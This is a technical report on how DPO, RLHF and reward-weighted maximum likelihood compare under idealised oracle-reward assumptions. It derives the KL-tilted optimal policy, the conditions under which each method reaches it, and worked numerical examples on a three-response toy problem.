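# DPO, RLHF and weighted maximum likelihood compared at the population level

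## The oracle reward, the reference policy and the population view

A large language model first learns to continue text from a very large corpus, then to imitate good answers that people have written, and finally to favour the answers that people prefer. Three methods can be used for this last stage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates responses, a scoring function grades them, and an algorithm raises the probability of those with high grades, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the model to a record of which of two responses people chose, without generating responses during training. Weighted maximum likelihood is ordinary supervised training on sampled responses, with more weight on better responses.

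Researchers disagree about how closely the models these methods produce match. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, presented DPO as a simpler way to optimise the RLHF objective. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the two converge to the same policy only under a certain condition. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, argue that the answer depends on what the models involved can represent. We start with the simplest case, in which the true quality of every response is known, data are unlimited and optimisation is exact, because each method then reduces to a formula that is easy to compare with the others.

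### Prompts, responses and policies

A prompt x is the text that a user sends, and a response y is the complete text that comes back. A policy π(y|x) is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A language model is a policy because it gives a probability for each next token, and the product of those probabilities along a response is the probability of the response. In statistical terms, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the prompt as a covariate and the response as a structured outcome from a conditional distribution in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They also note that many RLHF methods treat prompts as independent and each response as a single action, so the analysis can proceed one prompt at a time.

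The reference policy π_ref is a fixed policy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations. Training starts from π_ref and penalizes drift away from it. Often π_ref also generates the responses that people or reward models judge.

The oracle reward r(x,y) is the true score of a response. Nobody observes it in practice, and Rafailov and colleagues treat it as a latent quantity behind people's choices. The idealised comparison assumes that r is known, and each method uses it differently. RLHF uses r in place of a learned scoring function, and weighted maximum likelihood uses r to weight its samples. DPO uses r only indirectly, by training on comparisons whose outcomes depend on it.

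### From rewards to comparisons

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that response y1 beats response y2 as

P(y1 beats y2 | x) = σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' latent rewards sets the probability that an annotator prefers one to the other. If the rewards are equal, each answer is preferred half the time. An answer with a reward higher by 1 is preferred 73.1% of the time, and one with a reward higher by 2 is preferred 88.1% of the time. Dividing the difference by a label temperature τ makes the labels noisier when τ is above 1 and more consistent when it is below 1. We use τ = 1 unless stated otherwise. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many models. Asked who the president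 of South Africa was, one model answered Jacob Zuma and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, with a warning that the officeholder may change. The annotator preferred the second answer. Under Bradley–Terry, that label is one random draw with the probability set by the two rewards.

The model is a strong assumption. It ranks the responses by a single score each, so it allows no cycles. If A beats B more often than not, and B beats C more often than not, then C cannot beat A more often than not. The model also requires odds to multiply. If B beats A at odds of 2.72 to 1, and C beats B at the same odds, C must beat A at 7.39 to 1. As Liu and colleagues stress, human feedback is noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next. A single score per response can only approximate it. The oracle setting ignores this problem and assumes that labels follow the formula.

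Since the formula contains only a difference of rewards, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the preference probabilities. Rewards of (0, 1, 2) and (−10, −9, −8) give the same probabilities, so no number of comparisons can tell them apart. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) uses this freedom to replace rewards of (2, 3, 1) with (1, 2, 0) and simplify a calculation. The constant may differ from prompt to prompt, so comparisons within prompts cannot show whether the best answer to one prompt is better than the best answer to another. Unlimited data would, however, reveal the scale of the rewards. Doubling (0, 1, 2) to (0, 2, 4) raises the chance that the third response beats the second from 73.1% to 88.1%.

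This ambiguity is not serious, because the choice of policy does not depend on the constant. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent when their difference is a function of the prompt alone, and they prove that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy under the RLHF objective. A policy's probabilities sum to one, so adding c(x) to every response's reward adds c(x) to every policy's expected reward and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

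### The three methods in practice

RLHF starts by collecting comparisons between responses, typically sampled from the reference policy π_ref. Developers then fit a reward model, usually a pretrained language model with its final layer replaced by a single scalar output, by maximising the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the choices. In the last stage, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the policy to raise the expected score minus β times the policy's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π_ref. β is the temperature, and a small β lets the reward dominate. This stage takes a lot of compute because the policy must keep generating new samples as it changes.

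DPO uses the same comparisons but fits no separate reward model. To derive it, Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for the optimal RLHF policy, solve it for the reward, and substitute the result into the Bradley–Terry likelihood. This gives a single classification loss on pairs, which developers minimise by ordinary supervised training. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling the pairs from the reference policy. When developers reuse public datasets whose source model is unavailable, as they often do, the paper recommends fitting π_ref by maximum likelihood on the preferred responses.

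Weighted maximum likelihood is older than the use of either DPO or RLHF on language models. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, developed it for simulated robots and game characters, building on Peters and Schaal's reward-weighted regression from 2007. Their method records a policy's actions and fits a new policy to them by supervised training, giving each action a weight that grows exponentially with its return. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, applied the idea to language models. They take responses from the reference policy, score them with a reward model, and weight each one's log-likelihood by exp(r/β) divided by a normaliser estimated within the training batch. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) places STaR and ReST, which train a model on its own generated answers, in the same family of reward-weighted supervised training.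 Cruder weights are also common in this family, and a method that keeps the good answers and discards the rest uses weights of one and zero.

### What "population level" means

A training run minimises the average loss over a finite dataset, which *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the empirical risk. The population risk is the expected loss over the distribution that generates the data. A population objective is a training objective written as this expectation.

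Suppose two responses have true rewards that differ by 1, so that the better one wins a comparison with probability 0.731. In 100 comparisons it might win 77 times, which gives a best-fitting reward gap of ln(77/23) = 1.21, or 69 times, which gives ln(69/31) = 0.80. At the population level, the expected share of wins, 0.731, replaces the observed share, and the fitted gap is exactly 1. Gopalan and colleagues make the same replacement to get from the DPO loss on a dataset to its population version.

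Shi and colleagues go further and assume what they call exact optimisation, with infinite preference data and no statistical or computational error. The comparison of the three methods relies on this idealisation. It leaves open the choice of pair distribution, from which the two responses in each comparison are drawn. If that distribution never produces some response, even unlimited data contain no information about that response.

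### Four sources of error

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the gap between a trained predictor and the best possible one into three parts. Approximation error is how far the best predictor in the model class falls short of the best possible one. Estimation error comes from minimising the empirical risk instead of the expected risk, and optimisation error comes from stopping the algorithm before it reaches the empirical minimum. Jiao and colleagues use the same division for neural networks but call the effect of finite samples "statistical error".

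All of this assumes a single risk to minimise. RLHF, DPO and weighted maximum likelihood each minimise a different one, so the objective itself is a fourth source of difference, which comes before the other three. Two methods could each reach the exact minimum of their population objective, with no error from the model class, the sample or the optimiser, and still produce different policies.

The distinction matters because an effect of finite sampling is easily mistaken for a difference between the population objectives. Shi and colleagues give a case in which the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity reduces the error to roughly k log d / n. If k is much smaller than d, RLHF needs far fewer comparisons. Both errors vanish as n grows, so RLHF's advantage here comes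 from finite sampling, and observing it in an experiment would not be evidence that the population objectives differ.

Unlimited data do not remove the error caused by a limited model class. A tabular policy class has a free probability for every response to every prompt, so it can represent any policy. Gopalan and colleagues point out that DPO's derivation assumes such a class, whereas a real network has far fewer parameters than there are prompt-response pairs. A target policy is realisable if the model class can represent it exactly. If the target is realisable, optimisation is exact, and unlimited data cover every response, the objective is the only remaining source of error.

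### Forward and reverse KL

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y)).

The KL divergence KL(P || Q) is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so there are two versions to distinguish when a policy π is trained towards a target π*. Forward KL, KL(π* || π), is an average over samples from the target, while reverse KL, KL(π || π*), is an average over samples from the trained policy.

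Take two outcomes and a target of (0.5, 0.5), and let the trained policy drift towards the first outcome. With natural logarithms:

| Trained policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 1.614 | 0.637 |
| (0.999, 0.001) | 2.761 | 0.685 |

For the target (0.5, 0.5) and the policy (0.9, 0.1), forward KL is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = 0.511, and reverse KL is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.368. As the policy's probability for the second outcome falls to zero, forward KL grows without limit, because half of the target's samples are still that outcome. Reverse KL approaches log 2 = 0.693, because it weights each outcome by the policy's probability. Reverse KL is infinite when the policy gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the target. For example, if the target is (1,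 0) and the policy is (0.9, 0.1), reverse KL is infinite and forward KL is only 0.105.

This is why forward KL is usually called mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, as in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026). These labels can mislead, because they describe how a policy compromises when it cannot match its target exactly. If it can match the target, both divergences are zero at the same policy.

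The methods compared here use both forward and reverse KL. Maximum likelihood minimises a forward KL with the data distribution as its target. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) explains that the expected negative log-likelihood and the forward KL differ only by the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the model, so minimising one minimises the other. The same paper rewrites the RLHF objective as a reverse KL to a particular target. This reverse KL is different from the penalty inside RLHF, which measures distance from the starting point π_ref.

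### Notation and the running example

Papers use different symbols for the same quantities. For instance, Liu and colleagues write τ for the KL penalty coefficient, which most of the literature calls β. This report uses the following notation.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | the policy in training |
| π_ref | the reference policy |
| r | the oracle reward |
| β | temperature: the price of KL divergence from π_ref |
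| τ | label temperature: the noise in comparisons |
| π* | tilted policy: π_ref times exp(r/β), divided by Z |
| Z | normaliser: the average of exp(r/β) under π_ref |
| h(y) | log-ratio: log-probability of y under π minus that under π_ref |
| β h(y) | implicit reward, which DPO reads off a policy |

One small example accompanies the formulas. It has a single prompt and three possible responses, so every expectation is a sum of three terms.

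| Response | π_ref | r |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 |

The reference policy produces the worst response most often and the best one least often. Its average reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. Under the Bradley–Terry model, B beats A and C beats B with probability 0.731 each, and C beats A with probability 0.881.

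## KL-regularised reinforcement learning and its optimal policy

The last stage of RLHF looks for the policy with the highest value of

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π || π_ref).

The first term is the policy's average reward and the second is the KL penalty. We derive the optimal policy for one prompt at a time, so we omit x from the notation.

In the running example with β = 1, the reference policy has J = 0.7, because its average reward is 0.7 and its KL penalty is zero. A policy that always answers C gets the highest possible reward, 2, but its KL divergence from π_ref is log(1/0.2) = 1.609, so J = 2 − 1.609 = 0.391. Rearranging J gives the optimal policy, which has a higher J than either.

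### Deriving the optimal policy

The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so both terms fit under one expectation:

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) ].

Taking out a factor of −β gives

J(π) = −β E_π[ log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β ].

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

J(π) = −β E_π[ log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ) ].

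The denominator is a positive weight for each response, but the weights do not sum to one. Their sum is Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), and dividing by Z turns them into the tilted policy π*. Replacing the denominator by Z π*(y) gives

J(π) = −β E_π[ log(π(y) / π*(y)) − log Z ] = β log Z − β KL(π || π*).

Z does not depend on π, so maximising J means minimising KL(π || π*). This divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so the tilted policy π* is the unique optimum, with J(π*) = β log Z. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, obtains the same result from a more general identity and stresses that the argument needs no differentiation or convexity theory. Z must be finite, which holds if the reward is bounded above.

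At β = 1 the example works out as follows.

| Response | π_ref | exp(r) | π_ref × exp(r) | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 7.389 | 1.478 | 0.529 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 2.793 | 1 |

The mean reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35 at a KL divergence of 0.323 from the reference policy. The new mean reward minus the divergence is 1.027, which equals log Z, as the derivation requires. The odds of C against A rise from 0.4 to 2.96, a factor of exp(2) = 7.39. Z cancels from this ratio, which is useful for real models, where Z is a sum over every possible text and nobody can compute it.

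### The loss of any other policy

Subtracting J(π) from J(π*) = β log Z gives the reverse-KL value identity:

J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π || π*).

The identity is exact for every policy, however it was trained. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, use it to calculate how much value a method loses, even with infinite data and exact optimisation, if it converges to a policy other than π*. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs unit tests on code. These rewards are about as close to an oracle reward as is available in practice.

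| Policy at β = 1 | (A, B, C) | Mean reward | KL from π_ref | J | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.327 |
| Reference without A | (0, 0.6, 0.4) | 1.400 | 0.693 | 0.707 | 0.320 |
| Always C | (0, 0, 1) | 2.000 | 1.609 | 0.391 | 0.637 |
| Tilted | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | 1.350 | 0.323 | 1.027 | 0 |

Discarding the worst response and renormalising gives a higher mean reward than the tilted policy, but more than twice the KL divergence from the reference policy, so J is barely higher than it is for the reference policy. Shu and colleagues conclude more generally that keeping only the correct answers is a different objective from maximising J. The KL term is meant to leave some probability on lower-reward responses that are likely under the reference policy.

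The loss for leaving out A is also finite, 0.320, although A makes up 17.9% of the tilted policy's responses. The forward KL would be infinite. Methods that fit the same target by forward KL, such as weighted maximum likelihood, therefore have the same optimum but rank imperfect policies differently.

### Responses that the reference policy never gives

If π_ref(y) = 0, then π*(y) = 0 whatever the reward of y, because any policy that gives y positive probability has infinite KL divergence from π_ref.

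Suppose the example had a fourth response D with a reward of 10. The tilted policy would never produce D if the reference policy never did. If the reference policy produced D once in a thousand times, and the other three probabilities shrank in proportion, the tilted policy at β = 1 would produce D 89% of the time. A language model normally gives every sequence of tokens a positive probability, so exact zeros are rare, but very small probabilities are common and the tilt can raise them only by a limited factor. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 1, Z is at least 1, so no response becomes more than 2.72 times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

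### Earlier forms of the formula

Statistical physics used the exponential form long before language models existed. The Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution gives each state a probability proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). The tilted policy has the same form, with reward in place of negative energy, β in place of temperature, and π_ref as the base distribution. The statement that this distribution maximises an average minus a KL divergence is called the Gibbs variational principle.

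Control theorists reached the formula in the 2000s. Dymetman credits Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), whose work he treats as independent. In Todorov's version, described in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012), a controller chooses the probabilities of a system's next state and is penalised for their KL divergence from the passive dynamics, which is how the system would behave if left alone. Without that penalty, the controller would put all probability on the best next state, just as a policy without a KL penalty always answers C. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009) then recast this class of control problems as statistical inference.

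Relative entropy policy search, which Peters, Mülling and Altun introduced in 2010, puts a limit on the KL divergence instead of the penalty used in RLHF. *Learning walk and trot from the same objective* (2019) describes the method as maximising expected reward subject to a KL divergence of at most ε from the old distribution. *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (2019) shows that the temperature is the Lagrange multiplier of this constraint. In the running example, ε = 0.323 gives the same policy as β = 1. Policy search methods usually measure the divergence from the previous iteration's policy, according to the review *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), whereas RLHF measures it from a fixed π_ref.

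Ziegler and colleagues stated the optimum for language models in 2019 without a derivation or a reference. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) gives essentially the proof above. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on the formula a year later. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents, with a whole sequence of states in place of a single response.

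### Oracle rewards and fitted rewards

In practice, the reward in J comes from a model r̂ fitted to comparisons. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) writes the objective this way, and the derivation still holds with r̂ in place of r. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref exp(r̂/β), so errors in the fitted reward carry over to the policy being targeted.

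With unlimited comparisons the error can vanish. Take a pair whose true reward difference is d, so that the first response wins with probability p = σ(d). If the reward model gives the pair a difference of d̂, its expected loss on that pair is

−p log σ(d̂) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d̂)).

This is smallest when σ(d̂) = p, which means d̂ = d. A reward model that can represent the oracle reward achieves this on all pairs at once, so it recovers every reward difference if the comparisons connect all the responses. For example, comparing A with B and B with C is enough to recover the difference between A and C, which is the sum of the other two differences.

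What remains unknown is a constant for each prompt, which does not affect the optimal policy. The fitted reward and the oracle reward therefore have the same optimal policy if four conditions hold:

- the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with τ = 1;
- the comparisons connect every response that the reference policy can give;
- the reward model can represent the oracle reward;
- the fit reaches the minimum of the expected loss.

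With another label temperature the fit recovers r/τ, which changes the effective β.

If every fitted reward is within ε of the oracle reward, the log-probability of each response under the optimal policy changes by at most 2ε/β. The exponent and the normaliser each contribute up to ε/β. Shu and colleagues prove a bound of this form for imperfect verifiers.

The distinction also affects the reason for the KL penalty. Ji and colleagues give the usual one, that the penalty stops the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. An oracle reward has no errors to exploit, so the penalty needs another justification in the idealised setting.

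### Does the objective have a justification?

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) argues that learning theory has not justified the choice of the KL-regularised objective J. Existing guarantees show that an algorithm approaches the optimum of J with the true reward, which takes for granted that J is the right objective. Moreover, the data consist of preferences, and alignment can be defined without mentioning rewards.

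The paper's most concrete objection is that β cannot be treated like a regulariser in ordinary machine learning, which compensates for a shortage of data and should fade as data accumulate. Letting β go to zero makes the optimal policy deterministic, which is undesirable in a language model, while keeping β fixed ties the policy to π_ref however much data arrive.

*Beyond RLHF* starts instead from an ideal language model q and assumes that people prefer the responses that q makes more likely:

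P(y1 beats y2) = q(y1)^γ / (q(y1)^γ + q(y2)^γ).

This is a Bradley–Terry model whose reward r(y) is γ log q(y), so q is proportional to exp(r/γ). Minimising the reverse KL to q is equivalent to maximising E_π[r] + γ H(π), where H(π) is the entropy of the policy π. The practical version estimates r from comparisons and adds the usual KL penalty, so its objective is the RLHF objective plus an entropy term. The paper proves that, without the KL penalty, the forward KL from q to the trained policy falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons.

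In the running example with γ = 1, the ideal model is (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) and the tilted policy is (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). The tilted policy would equal the ideal model if π_ref were uniform. The two views therefore differ on whether the reference policy is part of the target's definition or only an aid to learning.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats π_ref as a prior, exp(r/β) as evidence and π* as the posterior. On this reading, the KL term is part of the definition of the target, so more comparisons make r more accurate but don't change its weight relative to the prior. The penalty is useful even when the reward is perfect, because without it the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. The paper cites reports of such degeneration in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

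The prior π_ref matters a great deal in language. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. Under a target proportional to exp(r/γ), with no prior and γ = 1, nonsense would need a reward about 1,080 below that of a good response for all of it together to be no more likely than that one response. A smaller γ reduces this gap in proportion. In the tilted policy, however, π_ref already makes nonsense rare, so the reward only has to rank plausible responses.

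The Bayesian reading does not explain which β to use. Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that it gives little guidance on such choices, and Korbak and Dymetman's paper of the same year describes β as a hyperparameter "without a clear meaning". *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) derives a KL penalty directly from learning theory, in the form KL/λ, using guarantees on the reward that a policy learned from logged data will earn. But the best λ in such guarantees usually grows with the sample size, which weakens the penalty, so this derivation does not explain which β to use either.

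The experiments in *Beyond RLHF* are inconclusive. In a toy problem with a random target and a random reference policy, RLHF levels off at a non-zero distance from the target even when β is tuned for each sample size, while the corrected objective keeps approaching it. This difference follows from generating the preferences from a target unrelated to π_ref. On summarisation with Pythia models, GPT-4 compared each method's outputs with human-written summaries. The corrected objective won 73.0% of comparisons and RLHF won 72.0% at 2.8 billion parameters, rising to 84.0% and 82.0% at 6.9 billion. With 600 test examples, gaps of one or two points are about the size of the sampling error in a single evaluation.

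### Should win rate replace reward?

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, ask which evaluations of a model follow from preference data alone. They set two conditions. When there is only one prompt, one response and one competing response, the evaluation must increase with the probability that the response beats its competitor. The evaluation must also weight cases by how often they occur, so an equal mixture of two models receives the average of their evaluations. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts or competitors.

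The first condition determines what an individual comparison can contribute to an evaluation, and the second requires the evaluation to be an average over these comparisons. Zhang and Ranganath prove that the only evaluations that meet both conditions are averages of h(P(y beats y0)), where y comes from the model, y0 comes from a fixed competitor, and h is an increasing function. With h(p) = p, this average is the ordinary win rate.

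Average reward passes the test under the Bradley–Terry model. If h(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), then h(P(y beats y0)) = r(y) − r(y0), and averaging this over the policy's responses gives the policy's mean reward minus a constant. The criticism is therefore strongest when the Bradley–Terry model fails, which cannot happen in the oracle setting.

The KL term does not meet the conditions, and the best reply is that they exclude its purpose in advance. An evaluation that averages over mixtures is linear in the policy, and some deterministic policy always maximises a linear function, so variety among responses can never count in a policy's favour. In the running example, always answering C beats the reference policy 76.0% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the tilted policy, so win rate alone favours the collapse to a single response that *Beyond RLHF* treats as a defect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue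 that the whole distribution has value even if the reward is perfect, partly because developers can use it to measure a model's uncertainty. Zhang and Ranganath do allow a KL penalty, but as protection against overfitting an estimated preference model.

With a KL penalty, the choice of h affects the optimum. The optimal policy weights each response y by π_ref(y) exp(w(y)/β), where w(y) is the average of h over the competitor's responses. For the ordinary win rate against the reference policy, w is 0.355 for A, 0.569 for B and 0.760 for C. Unlike the rewards, these values are not equally spaced, so no β reproduces the tilted policy exactly, but β = 0.2 comes very close, giving (0.173, 0.303, 0.524). The optimal policies for the two objectives differ more when some responses have extreme rewards, because a win probability cannot exceed one.

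Zhang and Ranganath also tested whether such choices matter in training by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B on two preference datasets relabelled by an oracle judge. They compared three versions of h, four values of β and three ways of estimating preferences. No version of h was consistently best. Replacing RLHF's learned reward with the oracle judge lowered the win rate at every β on both datasets, although a more accurate reward should improve the target. The final training loss predicted the win rate better than any of the design choices. In these runs, optimisation error was large enough to hide differences between the objectives.

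## Weighted maximum likelihood and the policy it fits

The tilted policy π* is also the optimum of a supervised loss, so developers can aim for it without reinforcement learning. Weighted maximum likelihood takes responses from a fixed distribution q(y|x), the sampler, gives each one a non-negative weight w(x,y), and minimises

L(π) = −E_x E_q[ w(x,y) log π(y|x) ].

When w = 1, this is ordinary fine-tuning on the sampler's responses. Many published methods use this loss and differ only in q and w, which together determine the policy that training fits.

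### The induced policy

Take one prompt and let w̄ = Σ q(y) w(y) be its average weight, which must be positive and finite. Dividing q(y) w(y) by w̄ gives a probability distribution, the induced policy:

π_w(y) = q(y) w(y) / w̄.

The loss on this prompt is then an average under π_w:

−Σ q(y) w(y) log π(y) = −w̄ Σ π_w(y) log π(y).

Since −log π = log(π_w / π) − log π_w, the right-hand side equals

w̄ [ KL(π_w || π) + H(π_w) ],

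where H(π_w) is the entropy of the induced policy and does not depend on π. Averaging over prompts gives the induced-policy identity of Shu and colleagues:

L(π) = E_x[ w̄(x) KL(π_w || π) ] + constant.

Weighted maximum likelihood therefore minimises a forward KL to π_w. If the model class can represent π_w, the minimum is at π = π_w.

For example, suppose the samples come from the reference policy of the running example and A, B and C have weights of 1, 1 and 3. The products q(y) w(y) are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, their sum is 1.4, and the fitted policy is (0.357, 0.214, 0.429). A sampler that produced C three times as often relative to A and B, with all weights equal to 1, would give the same policy, because the fitted policy depends on q and w only through their product.

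The weights cannot be negative. If w(y) < 0, the term −w(y) log π(y) goes to −∞ as π(y) approaches zero, so the loss has no minimum. *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) therefore converts rewards into positive numbers before using them as weights.

A weight may also be random, for instance because it depends on a noisy label. The loss is linear in w, so with unlimited data only the average weight of each response matters.

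### Which weights induce the tilted policy

Setting π_w = π* and solving for the weight gives

w(x,y) = w̄(x) · π*(y|x) / q(y|x) = w̄(x) · [π_ref(y|x) / q(y|x)] · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Shu and colleagues call this the target-matching law. It is necessary and sufficient, provided the sampler can produce every response that π* can. The factor w̄(x) is free because it is the same for all responses to a prompt.

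If the samples come from π_ref, the ratio π_ref/q is 1 and the weight is exp(r/β)/Z, up to a per-prompt factor. In the running example at β = 1, the weights are 0.358 for A, 0.973 for B and 2.645 for C. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives the tilted policy (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). The loss needs no KL penalty or reference probabilities, because sampling from π_ref already accounts for the reference policy.

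Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same weights by expanding the forward KL from π* to the trained policy. This derivation shows that exponential weights are sufficient, and the target-matching law adds that they are necessary when the samples come from the reference policy.

When the data come from a sampler q other than π_ref, weighting by exp(r/β) alone gives the wrong target. If q samples A, B and C equally often, weights of exp(r) induce a policy π_w proportional to exp(r), which is (0.090, 0.245, 0.665). By the reverse-KL value identity, J for this policy is below its maximum by β KL(π_w || π*), or 0.047 here. The correction π_ref/q is 1.5 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.6 for C. Multiplying by it changes the weights from (1, 2.72, 7.39) to (1.5, 2.45, 4.43), which induce π* exactly.

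The correction requires the probability of each response under the sampler. Developers can compute it for samples from a model they control, but not for human-written answers or a public dataset of unknown origin. For example, Shu and colleagues point out that the derivation of Du and colleagues' method assumes samples from the reference policy, while its training uses fixed data. The induced policy is then the data distribution tilted by the learned reward, which differs from the tilted reference policy unless the data came from π_ref.

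### Leaving out the normaliser

Z(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt, so dropping it from the weight exp(r/β)/Z(x) multiplies all the weights for that prompt by Z(x). The induced policy stays the same because w̄(x) grows by the same factor. But w̄(x) is also the importance of the prompt in the identity, so dropping Z(x) changes that importance from 1 to Z(x).

Changing the baseline b(x) in the weight exp((r − b(x))/β) does not change the target policy for any prompt. Advantage-weighted regression uses the sampler's average reward V(x) as the baseline. If the samples come from the reference policy, the average weight w̄(x) is then exp(KL(π_ref || π*)), so prompts where the reference policy is further from the tilted policy π* get more weight.

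These differences can be very large. For example, suppose there are two maths problems, each with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reference policy solves the easy problem 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. The table gives the importance of the easy problem divided by that of the hard one.

| Weight | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| exp(r/β)/Z | 1 | 1 |
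| exp(r/β) | 2.17 | 9.00 |
| exp((r − V)/β) | 0.98 | 0.003 |
| 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | 9 | 9 |

At β = 0.1, leaving out the normaliser makes the easy problem nine times as important as the hard one, while the average-reward baseline makes the hard problem about 330 times as important as the easy one. These differences don't affect the optimum if the model can match the target on every prompt, because every KL divergence can then be zero. Otherwise, the importance of each prompt determines which prompts the model fits well and which it fits less well.

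When the reward comes from comparisons, which leave a constant for each prompt undetermined, leaving out Z also makes each prompt's importance depend on that constant. At β = 1, adding 5 to all rewards for one prompt multiplies its importance under the weight exp(r) by about 148. Dividing by Z removes this arbitrary factor. Fan proves the equivalence for a fixed prompt, where Z is a harmless constant, but then sums exp(r/β) log π over all prompts, which gives each prompt an importance of Z(x).

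Peng and colleagues found the baseline crucial to the performance of advantage-weighted regression. Without a cap on the weights, a baseline does not change the target within a prompt, so this benefit has to come from limited model classes, finite samples, imperfect optimisation or the cap they use to prevent very large gradients. With a cap, the baseline affects the target as well as the importance of the prompt. In the running example at β = 1, the baseline V = 0.7 gives weights of 0.497, 1.350 and 3.669, and capping them at 2 changes the induced policy to (0.236, 0.384, 0.380). If the developer instead divides by Z before capping at 2, the induced policy is (0.206, 0.335, 0.459).

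### Raw rewards and filters

The simplest weight is the reward itself. With samples from π_ref, weighted maximum likelihood then fits a policy proportional to π_ref(y) r(y). In the running example, the products are 0, 0.3 and 0.4, which normalize to the policy (0, 0.429, 0.571). Its average reward is 1.571, higher than the tilted policy's 1.350, but its KL divergence from π_ref is also higher, at 0.753 compared with 0.323. At β = 1, its J is therefore 0.209 lower than the tilted policy's, and more data or longer training cannot reduce this gap.

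Shu and colleagues give an even smaller example, with one correct and one wrong response that are equally likely under π_ref. At β = 1, the tilted policy gives the correct response 73.1% of the time. Weighting by the raw reward raises this to 100%, but the resulting policy scores log(1/0.731) = 0.313 lower on the KL-regularised objective because it moves too far from π_ref.

Another problem is that the raw-reward target depends on the zero point of the reward. Rewards of (1, 2, 3) give the same preferences and the same π* as (0, 1, 2), but using them as weights changes the target to (0.294, 0.353, 0.353). Rewards of (10, 11, 12) give a target of (0.467, 0.308, 0.224), which is close to the reference policy.

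Exponential weights are the only increasing function of the reward that gives the same policy when a constant is added to every reward. Suppose the weight is f(r). Adding a constant c to every reward leaves the induced policy unchanged only if f(r + c)/f(r) is the same for every r. The only increasing positive functions with this property for every c are multiples of exp(r/β), for some β > 0. If comparisons are the only evidence about the reward, any other increasing f makes the target policy depend on a constant that the data cannot determine.

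When the reward is either 0 or 1, the choice of f matters less because the induced policy depends only on the ratio of the correct-response weight to the wrong-response weight. Under the target-matching law, this ratio is exp(1/β). At β = 1, for example, a weight of 1 for correct responses and 0.368 for wrong ones gives the tilted policy. Discarding wrong responses corresponds to the limit as β approaches zero.

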